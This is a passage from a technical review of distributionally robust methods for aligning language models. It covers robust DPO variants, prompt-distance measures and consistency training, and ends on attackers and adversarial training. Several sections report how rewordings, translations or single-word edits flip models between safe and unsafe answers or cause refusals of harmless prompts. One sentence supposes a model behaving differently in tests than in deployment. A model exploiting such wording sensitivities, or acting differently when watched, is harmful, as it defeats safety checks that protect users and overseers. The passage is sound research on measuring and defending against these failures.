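At $\tau=1$ this is $\log 3\approx1.1$, the margin DPO would learn if 25% of annotators wanted practical steps. At $\tau=0.005$, which Xu and colleagues use for their larger models, it is only 0.011. With their $\beta$ of 0.01, the odds of the sympathetic answer over the practical one are then only about three times those in the reference model. A low temperature therefore keeps the model close to the reference wherever the annotators disagree. If nobody in the data preferred the practical answer, KLDPO would have no comparisons favoring it to upweight.

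Both algorithms fix a penalty weight or temperature and let the radius of the ambiguity set vary during training. The developer therefore has no stated ambiguity set to compare with the deployment distribution.

### What the theory assumes

Xu and colleagues also study how quickly the solution of the exact robust problem approaches its true value as the number of comparisons grows. They assume a log-linear model,

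$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta^\top\psi(x,y'))},$$

in which $\psi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features and training changes only the weights $\theta$. This makes the DPO loss convex in $\theta$, which is not true of a whole neural network. They expect the analysis to extend to smooth networks.

They also assume coverage, which means that the mean squared difference between the two answers is at least some $\kappa > 0$ in every direction of the feature space. This has to hold under every distribution in the ambiguity set, which limits how large the set can be. For example, if the set includes a distribution concentrated on fewer than $d$ comparisons, $\kappa$ is zero and the result gives no bound.

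Under these assumptions, the error in the robust parameters shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for DPO. The constants are also large. The theory limits the length of each feature vector to 1, so with 1,000 features $\kappa$ cannot exceed 0.004. If $\beta=0.1$ and the weight vector has length at most 1, the WDPO bound at 95% confidence needs about 17 billion comparisons before it improves on the trivial bound of 2, the greatest possible distance between two such vectors.

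*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* identifies a missing step in the proof by Xu and colleagues. They show that the observed and true robust losses are close for parameters fixed in advance, but then apply this result to parameters learned from the same data. The later paper supplies the missing argument for its own methods. Under further regularity conditions, it also proves that the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, and it extends this rate to WDPO and KLDPO. The slower rate seems to come from the earlier proof technique, so robustness itself may not require as much extra data as that rate suggests.

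### Emotions, reward mixtures and benchmarks

In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue short texts. A classifier scored the continuations for fear and anger, and the training preferences gave anger a weight of 0.1. They then evaluated the models with anger weights from 0 to 1. DPO did best near the training weight and got much worse as the weight on anger rose, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable and overtook it.

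The second experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers on 19 qualities. Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences based on pairs of these qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, and evaluated it on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and the overall score. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures for each of the three training pairs. The evaluation did not include safety, which ArmoRM also scores.

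These changes affect how the reward is calculated, but training and testing use the same scoring model. They fairly test whether a model can serve a different mix of known preferences, but not whether it avoids harmful answers when its users change.

In the third experiment, ArmoRM scored ten answers to each training prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair. Xu and colleagues then tested the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of general benchmarks. The table shows the share of points each model earned. The KLDPO results are for a temperature of 0.005 in the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.01 in the 8-billion-parameter model.

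| Benchmark | 3B, DPO | 3B, WDPO | 3B, KLDPO | 8B, DPO | 8B, KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| MATH (hard mathematics) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
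| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

KLDPO made large gains on instruction following and mathematics, but on the 8B model it lost 8 points on MuSR, and 10 at a temperature of 0.005. Most of this loss came from questions about where people believe objects are and how to assign people to teams. On the 1B model, both methods improved instruction following, from 0.48 to as much as 0.56 for KLDPO and 0.52 for WDPO, but both lost a little on GPQA and MuSR. Xu and colleagues did not train WDPO on the 8B model because its penalty requires calculating a second gradient at every step.

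The DPO models were weak baselines. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same three Llama models with ordinary DPO for one epoch (one pass through the data), also using preferences from ArmoRM. Their 8B model scored 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% on hard mathematics, close to the KLDPO results in the table. Xu and colleagues trained for two epochs, and after four their 8B DPO model had dropped from 62% to 53% on IFEval. Much of KLDPO's gain may therefore come from preventing overtraining, which a shorter run can also do. This doesn't explain the whole gain, since the 3B KLDPO model still scored 74% on IFEval, compared with 61.5% for Jian and Yang's DPO model. The comparison also omits the models' scores before preference training, so it cannot show whether KLDPO added new abilities or preserved old ones that DPO damaged.

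The settings show how hard it is to choose a radius in advance. WDPO's penalty coefficient was between 50 and 100 for GPT-2 and 10,000 times smaller, between 0.005 and 0.01, for the Llama models.

### Separating groups, prompts and labels

Other methods mostly differ in what they allow to vary. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic (2025), discussed by Xu and colleagues, build robust versions of both RLHF and DPO with total variation balls. Total variation is the Wasserstein distance when all outcomes are at distance 1 from each other, as in the example with three types of prompt. The radius limits the share of probability that can move, whether the shift is in the prompts or the preferences. They show theoretically that the optimization converges, and in tests they found better performance on tasks outside the training distribution.

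A single ball combines very different kinds of change, so Jian and Yang give each kind its own radius. The first limits how much group shares may change in total variation. The second limits how far prompts within each group may move in Wasserstein distance in the embedding space. The third, $\rho$, limits the probability that the preference label flips while the two candidate answers stay the same.

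The limit on flipped labels adds a simple term to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \rho\,\max(m,0).$$

If every label in the data agrees, the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. The extra term gives the loss a minimum at $m=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$ for any $\rho$ between 0 and 1/2. With $\rho=0.3$ this is the margin of 0.85 from the example about stress, and with $\rho=0.01$ it is about 4.6. Unlike KLDPO, this method can account for a reversed preference that never occurs in the data.

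In tests based on the same emotion dataset, Jian and Yang changed the group shares, replaced words in prompts with synonyms, changed the reward mixture, and did all three at once. They measured accuracy as how often a model ranks the preferred answer first. Under the combined shift, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 82.6% accuracy with DPO and 85.3% with the full method. On the leaderboard, the method raised the 8B model's score for instruction following from 75.4% to 79.6% at $\rho=0.005$ and changed the other five scores by at most 1.2 points. These gains are much smaller than KLDPO's, but the DPO baseline was stronger.

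### Regressing on reward differences

A preference label records which answer won but not by how much. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* keeps this information. In each round, the current model $\pi_t$ writes two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, a reward model scores them, and training minimizes

$$\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2,$$

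where $\eta$ sets the size of the change per round. The model thus learns to favour an answer in proportion to its lead in reward. The robust version takes the worst case over a Wasserstein, Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared ball around each round's data, which include the reward differences.

The paper repeats the emotion and ArmoRM tests and adds one on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Its methods outperformed earlier robust and ordinary ones on unseen mixtures of preferences and across model and dataset sizes. Part of this advantage may come from the richer training signal, because DPO uses neither the reward differences nor new answers that the model generates during training. The methods also need a reward model that remains accurate on those answers, and they would not correct an error shared by every distribution in the ball.

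### Reweighting parts of an answer

Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, reweight parts of answers instead of whole comparisons. Their method builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a form of RLHF that rewards individual tokens. A long solution to a mathematics problem usually contains many routine steps and a few at which it can go wrong. The method divides each answer into at most eight spans, starting new ones at tokens to which the model had given a probability below 5%. It then takes the worst case over a divergence ball around the spans in each batch, so training concentrates on the spans with the highest losses.

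Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 mathematics problems. The table shows its accuracy on tests that differ from the training data to varying degrees.

| Test | Main change | RTO | Chi-squared ball | Kullback–Leibler ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Little change | 73.2% | 78.7% | 77.3% |
| GSM8K with a cue to reason step by step | Prompt format | 74.4% | 79.5% | 77.4% |
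| GSM8K in Spanish | Language | 66.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| MATH-500 | Harder problems | 18.0% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 26.3% | 27.3% | 26.3% |

The improvement is not consistently larger where the shift is larger. With the chi-squared ball, accuracy rose by 5.5 points on the test closest to the training data but by only 0.8 points on the same problems in Spanish. The 4.4-point gain on MATH-500 amounts to 22 more problems out of 500. Almost all of that gain disappeared when whole answers were reweighted instead of spans, which left accuracy at 18.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

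On coding tasks with a Qwen model, the Kullback–Leibler version scored 70.2% on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, compared with 60.6% for RTO. Plain supervised fine-tuning reached 69.4%, so most of the robust method's gain over RTO only made up for RTO's drop below fine-tuning. On HumanEval, another coding test, the same version fell from 87.8% to 85.4%. The robust methods took about 16% longer to train than RTO. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

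### Optimizing the instruction

A developer who can't retrain a model can still choose the instruction that precedes each input. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) extends a method in which one language model writes candidate instructions, another tries them, and a statistical model of the scores guides the search for better ones. The robust version looks for instructions that do well under the worst weighting of the evaluation data. The paper describes a Kullback–Leibler ball around the evaluation distribution, but the implementation uses a Wasserstein ball around the task weights, with two tasks in each step. This ball covers changes in the mix of tasks but not in the examples within each task.

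Mean accuracy across 32 tasks rose from 71.9% to 75.6%. Accuracy improved on 18 tasks, stayed the same on eight and fell on six. Translation improved the most consistently, while accuracy fell from 89% to 78% on naming antonyms and from 48% to 38% on counting objects. The lowest accuracy on any task was 15% both before and after, so the method raised the average but not the worst-task accuracy. The abstract reports a rise from 61.3% to between 85% and 90% on making sentences more formal, but the paper's results by task show a rise from only 63% to 68%. The task-level figures are more credible because they belong to a complete set of results that matches the reported averages.

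### Robustness outside the chosen set

None of the leaderboard gains follows from a DRO guarantee, because the guarantee covers the training loss on comparisons, while the leaderboard measures the accuracy of answers to different kinds of question. A method may still help under shifts outside its uncertainty set. The best evidence on this comes from Jian and Yang, who trained versions with only one kind of protection and tested each under every shift. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the Qwen model.

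| Protection in training | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Group shares only | 76.8% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| Prompts only | 80.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| Labels only | 78.0% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
| All three | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 79.9% |

Training with small changes to the prompt embeddings protected the worst group better than reweighting groups did, even when the shift was a change in group shares. It also protected best against a change in preferences, ahead of the method designed for that shift. The gains look more like general regularization, in which a model that reacts less to small changes in its input also ranks new answers better. If they came mainly from matching the uncertainty set to the shift, each method should have done best against the shift it was designed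 for.

A developer cannot count on that kind of benefit for another model. In Jian and Yang's tests, WDPO beat DPO in nine of ten comparisons on the Qwen model but lost nine of ten on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Dr. DPO, a method for noisy preference data, had the worst average rank on both models, so robustness to errors in the training data did not carry over to these later shifts either.

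For safety, the choice of loss may matter more than the choice of uncertainty ball. The DPO loss measures disagreement with annotators, and robust training gives more weight to comparisons where the model disagrees with them. Suppose 90% of annotators want the model to refuse a dangerous request and 10% prefer an answer that complies. The optimal margin in favour of refusing is 2.2 under DPO, but under KLDPO it is 1.1 at a temperature of 1 and almost zero at a temperature of 0.005. KLDPO gives the 10% extra weight as if they were users who need protection, although their labels may be mistakes or the work of an attacker. Protecting against label flips has a similar effect. A developer could avoid this by excluding such comparisons from the reweighting or by adding a separate constraint on harmful answers.

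## Support and distance in the space of prompts

Robust preference training often helped under shifts that its ambiguity set didn't describe, but those gains don't bound the loss in deployment. To get a bound, a developer has to specify which prompts can occur, how far apart they are, and how quickly the loss changes from one to another. A newsvendor can do this because demand is a single number. All three are much harder to specify for text, and much of the statistical theory requires inputs of fixed length, which prompts don't have.

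### Unseen kinds of prompt

Suppose users start sending the assistant a new kind of prompt that always draws a harmful answer. As before, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 with all distances equal to 1 lets 5% of traffic move to the new kind. The worst-case harm rate is then about 5.07% for the original version and 5.08% for the retrained one. If the developer eliminated every harmful answer to the three known types, the original version's worst-case rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points, to 5%, because the new prompts would still draw harmful answers.

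The developer could instead leave the new type of prompt out of the ambiguity set. At the same radius, the worst-case harm rate over the three known types is 0.32% for the original version and about 0.18% for the retrained one, so the bound does differ between them. But if the new type makes up 1% of traffic, the original version's actual harm rate is about 1.07%, more than three times its bound. The developer therefore has to choose between leaving unseen prompts unprotected and accepting a bound that hardly depends on the model.

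Shrinking the radius helps only if the developer knows a lot about future traffic. The radius must be at most 0.00032 to admit the new kind and keep the original version's bound below 0.1%, which allows unseen kinds to make up to about one prompt in 3,100. The developer could also assume that unseen kinds cause harm less often. An assumed harm rate of 10% gives a bound of 0.57%. A developer could estimate this rate by withholding one known kind of hostile prompt from training and testing the model on it, but the next unseen kind may be nothing like the withheld one.

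Prompts also change in ordinary use. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studied WildChat, a collection of a million queries sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Later prompts tended to be longer and to include explicit formatting rules. A typical early prompt asks for sentences containing the word "impartial", while a later one asks the model to write detailed instructions for an image generator under a list of guidelines. The developer's choice of which prompts count as similar determines whether the later prompt is a new kind or a variant of an old one.

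### Three ways to measure distance

Edit distance counts the word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one prompt into another. Embedding distance compares the vectors a model uses to represent the two prompts. For judged similarity, a person or a model decides whether the prompts ask for the same thing.

These measures can rank the same pairs of prompts differently. The answer to "Can dogs eat carrots?" is yes, but the answer to "Can dogs eat grapes?" is no, because grapes can poison dogs. The table compares the question about grapes with three other prompts.

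| Compared with "Can dogs eat grapes?" | Words to change | Embedding distance | Same right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can dogs eat carrots?" | 1 | Probably small, since the topic is the same | No |
| "¿Pueden los perros comer uvas?" (a Spanish translation) | 5 | Small or large, depending on how well the embedding handles Spanish | Yes |
| "Is it OK to give my puppy the fruit that raisins are made from?" | 14 | Probably small | Yes |

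If each prompt may change by one word, the ball around the grapes question includes the question about carrots but not the paraphrase. Including the paraphrase takes a radius of 14 words. A ball that large also contains every harmful request of up to 14 words, because 14 changes are enough to turn the four-word grapes question into any prompt of that length.

Differences in wording also do not explain some learned misbehaviour. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) paraphrased test queries to share far fewer words with the training queries. On questions about physical safety, paraphrasing had little consistent effect on how often the models misbehaved. On questions about gender equality, it substantially reduced misbehaviour in the Qwen models, but the rates stayed well above those of the base models. A developer who used edit distance would have expected the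 paraphrased queries to be much safer than they were.

Judged similarity is closest to what the developer wants, but it has no formula that an optimizer could use to search for the worst nearby prompt. The judgments are also imprecise. *Apples to Apples* (2026) argues that paraphrases rarely have exactly the same meaning, even if the difference is unimportant in many contexts. Small differences can add up, so a series of rewordings that a judge accepts one at a time may end in a different request.

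### How much a small change in wording matters

Even with an agreed distance, the Wasserstein bound is useful only if the loss changes little between nearby prompts. Under word edit distance, two different prompts are always at least 1 apart. If the loss is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and it equals 1 if changing a single word can turn a harmless answer into a harmful one. The bound is then the average loss plus the radius. If users change one word in every 20 prompts on average, the radius is 0.05 and the bound for the original assistant is again 5.07%.

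In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that language models refused and used the models' internal states to choose an influential word in each. Replacing that word with a synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. Edit distance treats both replacements as equally small. The larger figures don't describe a typical edit, but a worst-case bound has to cover the most influential edits.

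They also added single words, such as slurs and names of violent crimes, to harmless prompts that one model almost never refused. The refusal rate rose 37 points more than with neutral words. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request, so this edit arguably did change the meaning.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) changed the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows the accuracy each model lost, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

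| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Symbols or blank lines around the prompt | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Typos reduced every model's performance more than a complete rewording did. This may be because GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, made the questions clearer. On one benchmark, some pairs of changes lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by up to about 45%, far more than single changes did, and the order of the two changes mattered. A developer who estimated the slope of the loss from single edits to clean prompts could therefore underestimate it.

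Averages can hide how often individual prompts get a different kind of response when they are reworded or translated. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, Chinese, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe response in the original form but an unsafe one in another. In a separate test with 250 harmless prompts, the models answered 6% to 18% in the original form but refused them in another.

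Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the original requests, and no other form had a higher rate. An ambiguity set that reweights the five forms as groups therefore has a worst case of 14.9%. If each request can instead take its own most dangerous form, the worst case is 27.8%, the share of requests that drew an unsafe answer in at least one form. Repeating the original prompts five times produced no new unsafe answers from GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3, so randomness explains none of the corresponding changes in those models. The researchers did not run this check on Gemini.

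Seegmiller and Preum's main experiment shows that measured distance can also fail to predict the effect of a shift in the whole distribution. They fine-tuned three base models on WildChat data from particular periods, user groups and locations, and tested them on prompts from others. They had GPT-4o choose between each model's answers and those of a model trained on data from the target setting. They measured the shift with MAUVE, which compares how two collections of text are distributed across regions of an embedding space. A score near 1 means the collections are very similar, and random samples of the same data scored 0.96.

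| What changed | MAUVE similarity | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The change in user group was the smallest by this measure, yet the models lost about twice as often after it as after a change in time. Similarity was 0.61 for the change in user group and 0.05 for the change in location, but the share of losses was nearly the same. Within the time comparisons, distance and losses both rose as the time gap grew.

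The study's design explains part of this pattern. In the time comparisons, both models could train on the same early months, but in the other comparisons they trained on different groups or places. The share of losses also measures only how often a model was worse, not by how much. Seegmiller and Preum therefore give good evidence that MAUVE alone cannot set a safety radius, but they do not show that a change of user group makes a model twice as dangerous as a change in time.

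### Conversations of any length

A conversation can be four words long or as long as a book, and an agent's record grows with every tool call. There is therefore no single number of dimensions $d$ to use in the rules that shrink the radius more slowly when $d$ is larger.

Theoretical guarantees for language models tend to fix the dimension from the start. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Each task is a linear regression described by $d$ numbers, and the model is a single layer of simplified attention. For a Wasserstein ball of order 2 and radius $\rho$ around a Gaussian distribution of tasks, they bound the worst-case loss by

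$$\mathcal{L}_0 + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N} + O\!\left(\frac1N\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the loss without a shift, $m$ is the size of an attention head and $N$ is the number of examples. A larger $m$ lets the model tolerate a larger radius, hence the title. Their synthetic experiments agree closely with this prediction, but tests on 21 pretrained models gave only qualitative support. The result concerns errors in predicting numbers, so it does not imply that larger chatbots are safer under a shift in prompts.

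An embedding gives every conversation the same dimension, but it has to discard information. A vector of 1,000 components with 16 bits each has at most $2^{16{,}000}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts exceeds this once they are longer than about 1,025 tokens, so some different texts must share a vector. Most of those texts are gibberish, but the same compression can obscure a single instruction in a long document.

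Edit distance has a related problem. If it counts changed words, two long conversations on the same subject may be thousands of units apart. Dividing by length avoids this but gives short, important changes a tiny distance. Adding a 20-word instruction to a 10,000-word document then changes it by a distance of only about 0.002, even if the instruction determines what an agent does next.

The developer could apply the ambiguity set to each step of a task, but risks accumulate over steps as they do over prompts. If each step has the worst-case harm rate of 5.07% and the steps are independent, a 100-step task has an over 99% chance of at least one harmful step. The developer can avoid this by treating the whole task as one outcome, but then needs a distance between whole tasks.

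### Embedding balls and learned distances

One repair is to place the Wasserstein ball in an embedding space, as the robust versions of DPO do. For the bound to apply to prompts, nearby vectors must correspond to real prompts, and the ball must contain the prompts that users will send. Jian and Yang's accuracy gains suggest that such a ball can help in training, but they are not a test of either condition.

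A second repair is to learn the distance from data. In Guo (2026), in *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a model predicts a set of possible outcomes and chooses a Wasserstein radius for the current situation. It can also choose a ground distance of the form

$$d(z,z') = \|A(z-z')\|,$$

in which the matrix $A$ makes some directions longer than others. The experiments used ordinary Euclidean distance, so they tested only the learned radius.

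The task was to divide money among 20 American stocks on each of 515 trading days. The learned radius was on average about 31% smaller than the best fixed one, and gave an annual return of 26.3%, compared with 27.5% for the fixed radius. The learned radius was meant to cover 90% of forecast errors but covered only 75.5%, because training also rewarded small radii and good returns. Guo suggests a conformal adjustment if the user needs strict coverage, though even that would not guarantee that the ball contains the true distribution.

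A learned distance between prompts could build on measurements by Zhang and colleagues, who scored words by how far adding each one moved a model's internal state in a direction linked to refusal. On 40 words in new prompts, the rank correlation between this score and the change in refusal ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 across models. A distance based on the score would treat adding an influential word as a larger change than adding an unimportant one. But the rankings differed considerably between models, so each model would need its own distance. The developer would also have to assume that scores for single words remain accurate when users rewrite whole prompts.

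### Ambiguity sets made by generative models

Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, replace the ball with a family of distributions that a generative model can produce. They mainly use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. With $\phi$ for its parameters and $J$ for its loss in reconstructing the nominal data, the stress test becomes

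$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_\phi}[\ell(\theta,z)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\phi,P)\le\varepsilon.$$

The generator searches for data on which the decision does badly, but it must still be able to reproduce the original data. Up to terms that do not depend on $\phi$, the limit on $J$ also limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_\phi)$. This limit lets $P_\phi$ add new outcomes as long as it keeps the old ones. An ordinary Kullback–Leibler ball does not allow new outcomes, because it limits $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)$, which is infinite if $Q$ includes anything absent from $P$.

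Reversing the divergence does not by itself give a useful bound for the assistant. A mixture of 95% nominal traffic and 5% unseen harmful prompts has a reversed divergence of only $-\ln 0.95\approx0.051$, and its harm rate is about 5.06%. The set can give a smaller bound only if the generator cannot produce some of these mixtures, so the generator determines which unseen inputs count as possible.

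Wen and Yang's theory assumes that the generator can produce a distribution within a Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of any distribution that might occur. This gap can increase the error in the worst-case loss by as much as $L\Gamma$, where $L$ is the loss's Lipschitz constant. The guarantee therefore again depends on a sensible distance and a smooth loss. It also requires knowing $\Gamma$, which is difficult when the possible distributions include prompts that nobody has thought of.

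The method was tested on forecasts of carbon emissions from electricity, with training data from California in 2023 and 2024 and test data from 14 combinations of region and year. The average squared error was 0.0450 with ordinary training, 0.0342 with a Wasserstein set, 0.0288 with a Kullback–Leibler set, 0.0230 with a Wasserstein ball in a generative model's internal space, and 0.0163 with the new method. Adding ordinary samples from a diffusion model to the training data lowered the error to 0.0271, about 60% of the new method's improvement over ordinary training. Realistic extra data seem to matter at least as much as the search for the worst case.

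Here too, greater distance did not mean greater error, although the data were numeric. Queensland's 2021 data were further from the training data than its 2024 data (0.31 compared with 0.22), but ordinary training had a lower error on the 2021 data (0.070 compared with 0.089).

The paper also includes a test on images of handwritten digits but none on text. For prompts, the natural generator is a language model. It can give every string some positive probability, which formally solves the support problem, but the probability of a new technique may be so small that the search never finds it. The method would also need a grader that is reliable on every prompt the generator writes.

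### Training for the same behaviour across rewordings

A developer can try to make the model respond to what a prompt asks for and ignore its wording, instead of defining a better distance. If the loss were the same for every wording of a request, a change in wording could not raise the average loss, and the developer would need an ambiguity set only over requests.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, group several versions of each request. Some are "anchors", such as multiple-choice questions, whose answers a program can check. The others are open-ended, including versions with misleading framings, and an imperfect judge model has to grade them. A simple penalty on differences between the versions can backfire. If the model fails on 5% of anchors and 35% of open-ended versions, it can remove the difference by failing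 on 35% of both. The researchers therefore treat the anchor's loss as a fixed target. With $R_c$ for the average loss on version $c$ and $R_a$ for the average loss on the anchors, the penalty is

$$\sum_{c\ne a}\big(R_c(\theta)-\mathrm{sg}[R_a(\theta)]\big)^2,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the penalty sends no gradient through the anchor. Training can then reduce the penalty only by changing the behaviour on open-ended versions.

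They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on versions produced by different models and procedures. The table shows the safety results.

| Model | Correct on the average prompt | Correct on every version of a request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.1% | 26.5% |
| Qwen, ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.0% | 13.7% |
| Qwen with the simple penalty | 62.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen with the anchor penalty | 88.2% | 60.8% |

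The anchor penalty made the model much more consistent, but for 39% of the requests it still failed on at least one version. The safety data came from a collection of harmful requests, so these results do not show whether the model also became more likely to refuse harmless prompts that look similar.

Wang and colleagues also measured how far the model's internal representations of the different versions lay from their common centre. The average distance fell from 86.5 with ordinary reinforcement learning to 71.5 with the anchor penalty. They interpret this as evidence that the model recognizes the shared intent, but they do not report whether the distances between different requests also shrank. Training can therefore change these distances, so a Wasserstein radius measured in the representations of the model being trained can cover different prompts after each update. Computing the distances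 with a separate, fixed embedding model would avoid this.

The anchor method assumes that every request has a version with a reliably checkable answer, and that all the versions call for the same behaviour. Exam questions meet these assumptions most easily. *RoParQ* (2025) trains models to paraphrase a multiple-choice question and check that they would still choose the same option. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) requires rewritten questions to keep every number, unit, formula and condition needed for the solution. No comparable checklist exists for deciding whether two requests for advice are equally harmful.

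*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan et al., 2026) reports that its method reduced covert political bias and generalized to benchmarks not used in training. This is encouraging for a defined property such as political bias, but it gives no bound for new kinds of request.

### Inputs that are bounded enough

The standard ambiguity sets fit much better when the developer can list the inputs. Suppose an assistant processes a form with five fields and four options in each. There are only 1,024 possible forms, so the support is known, the length is fixed, and the number of fields that differ between two forms is a reasonable distance. If the system always gives the same output for the same form, the developer can test every form.

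Suppose all the forms are equally common and exactly one causes a harmful decision. Fifteen forms differ from the harmful one in one field, and 90 differ in two. With a radius of 0.05 changed fields per form, the worst-case harm rate is about 3.3%. Once the developer corrects the harmful decision, the harm rate is zero under every distribution of forms, a conclusion that a log of ordinary prompts could never support.

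Numeric forecasts are another good fit. *3D-Learning* (Wen, Fan and Yang, 2026) uses a diffusion-based ambiguity set to decide how much computing capacity to reserve for a language model service. The workload is uncertain, and the problem resembles the newsvendor's because reserving too little capacity slows the service and reserving too much wastes money. The operator can later compare each forecast with the actual workload, whereas the developer of a chatbot often never learns whether an answer caused harm.

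Text classification is only partly bounded. The developer knows all the possible labels, so an ambiguity set can cover changes in how common each label is, as long as the texts within each label stay similar. But the multiple-choice results in *Brittlebench* show that a model can still be sensitive to wording when its answers are limited.

A fixed list of tools and permitted settings limits what an agent can do, even if it reads arbitrary text. If no permitted action can cost more than 100 dollars, the expected loss per action is at most 100 dollars under any distribution of prompts. The developer can establish this limit without defining a distance between prompts, but establishing a limit below 100 dollars requires an assumption about how often the agent will choose the costly actions.

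## Shifts caused by attackers, users and the model

Besides a known support and a sensible distance, a DRO bound assumes that the ambiguity set is fixed before the developer chooses a model and that the measured loss is the true loss. Both assumptions are reasonable for newspaper sales. The first can fail in deployment because attackers study the model before choosing their prompts, users change their habits in response to it, and an agent's actions affect what it reads next. The second can fail if the model behaves differently in tests than in deployment.

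### Attackers need only one success

The min-max problem evaluates each model on the distribution in the ambiguity set that is worst for that model. A DRO bound therefore still holds against an attacker who has studied the model, as long as the distribution of all traffic stays inside the set. But the bound limits average loss, and an attacker may need only one harmful answer.

Suppose an attacker sends the original assistant 100 different hostile prompts, each with an independent 5% chance of drawing a harmful answer. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. For the retrained version, which has a 2% harm rate on hostile prompts, the chance is 86.7%. Retraining cuts the average harm rate on these prompts by more than half, but it reduces a persistent attacker's chance of success much less.

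Once the attacker finds a prompt that works, they can reuse or publish it, and the 5% rate measured before release no longer applies. If hostile prompts stay at 1% of traffic and all of them succeed, the overall harm rate is about 1.02%. A developer could guarantee that figure by limiting the hostile share, but the guarantee is of little use if one answer can cause serious damage.

A developer can instead treat an attacker's whole campaign as one outcome, with a loss of 1 if any answer in it is harmful. The average loss is then the share of campaigns that succeed. But protecting against the most skilled attacker requires an ambiguity set that includes a distribution with all its weight on the most effective campaign, and DRO then reduces to robust optimization.

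### WARDEN

Adversarial training, which corresponds to a Wasserstein ball of order infinity, searches for a damaging version of each training prompt. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which adds a Kullback–Leibler ball to this search.

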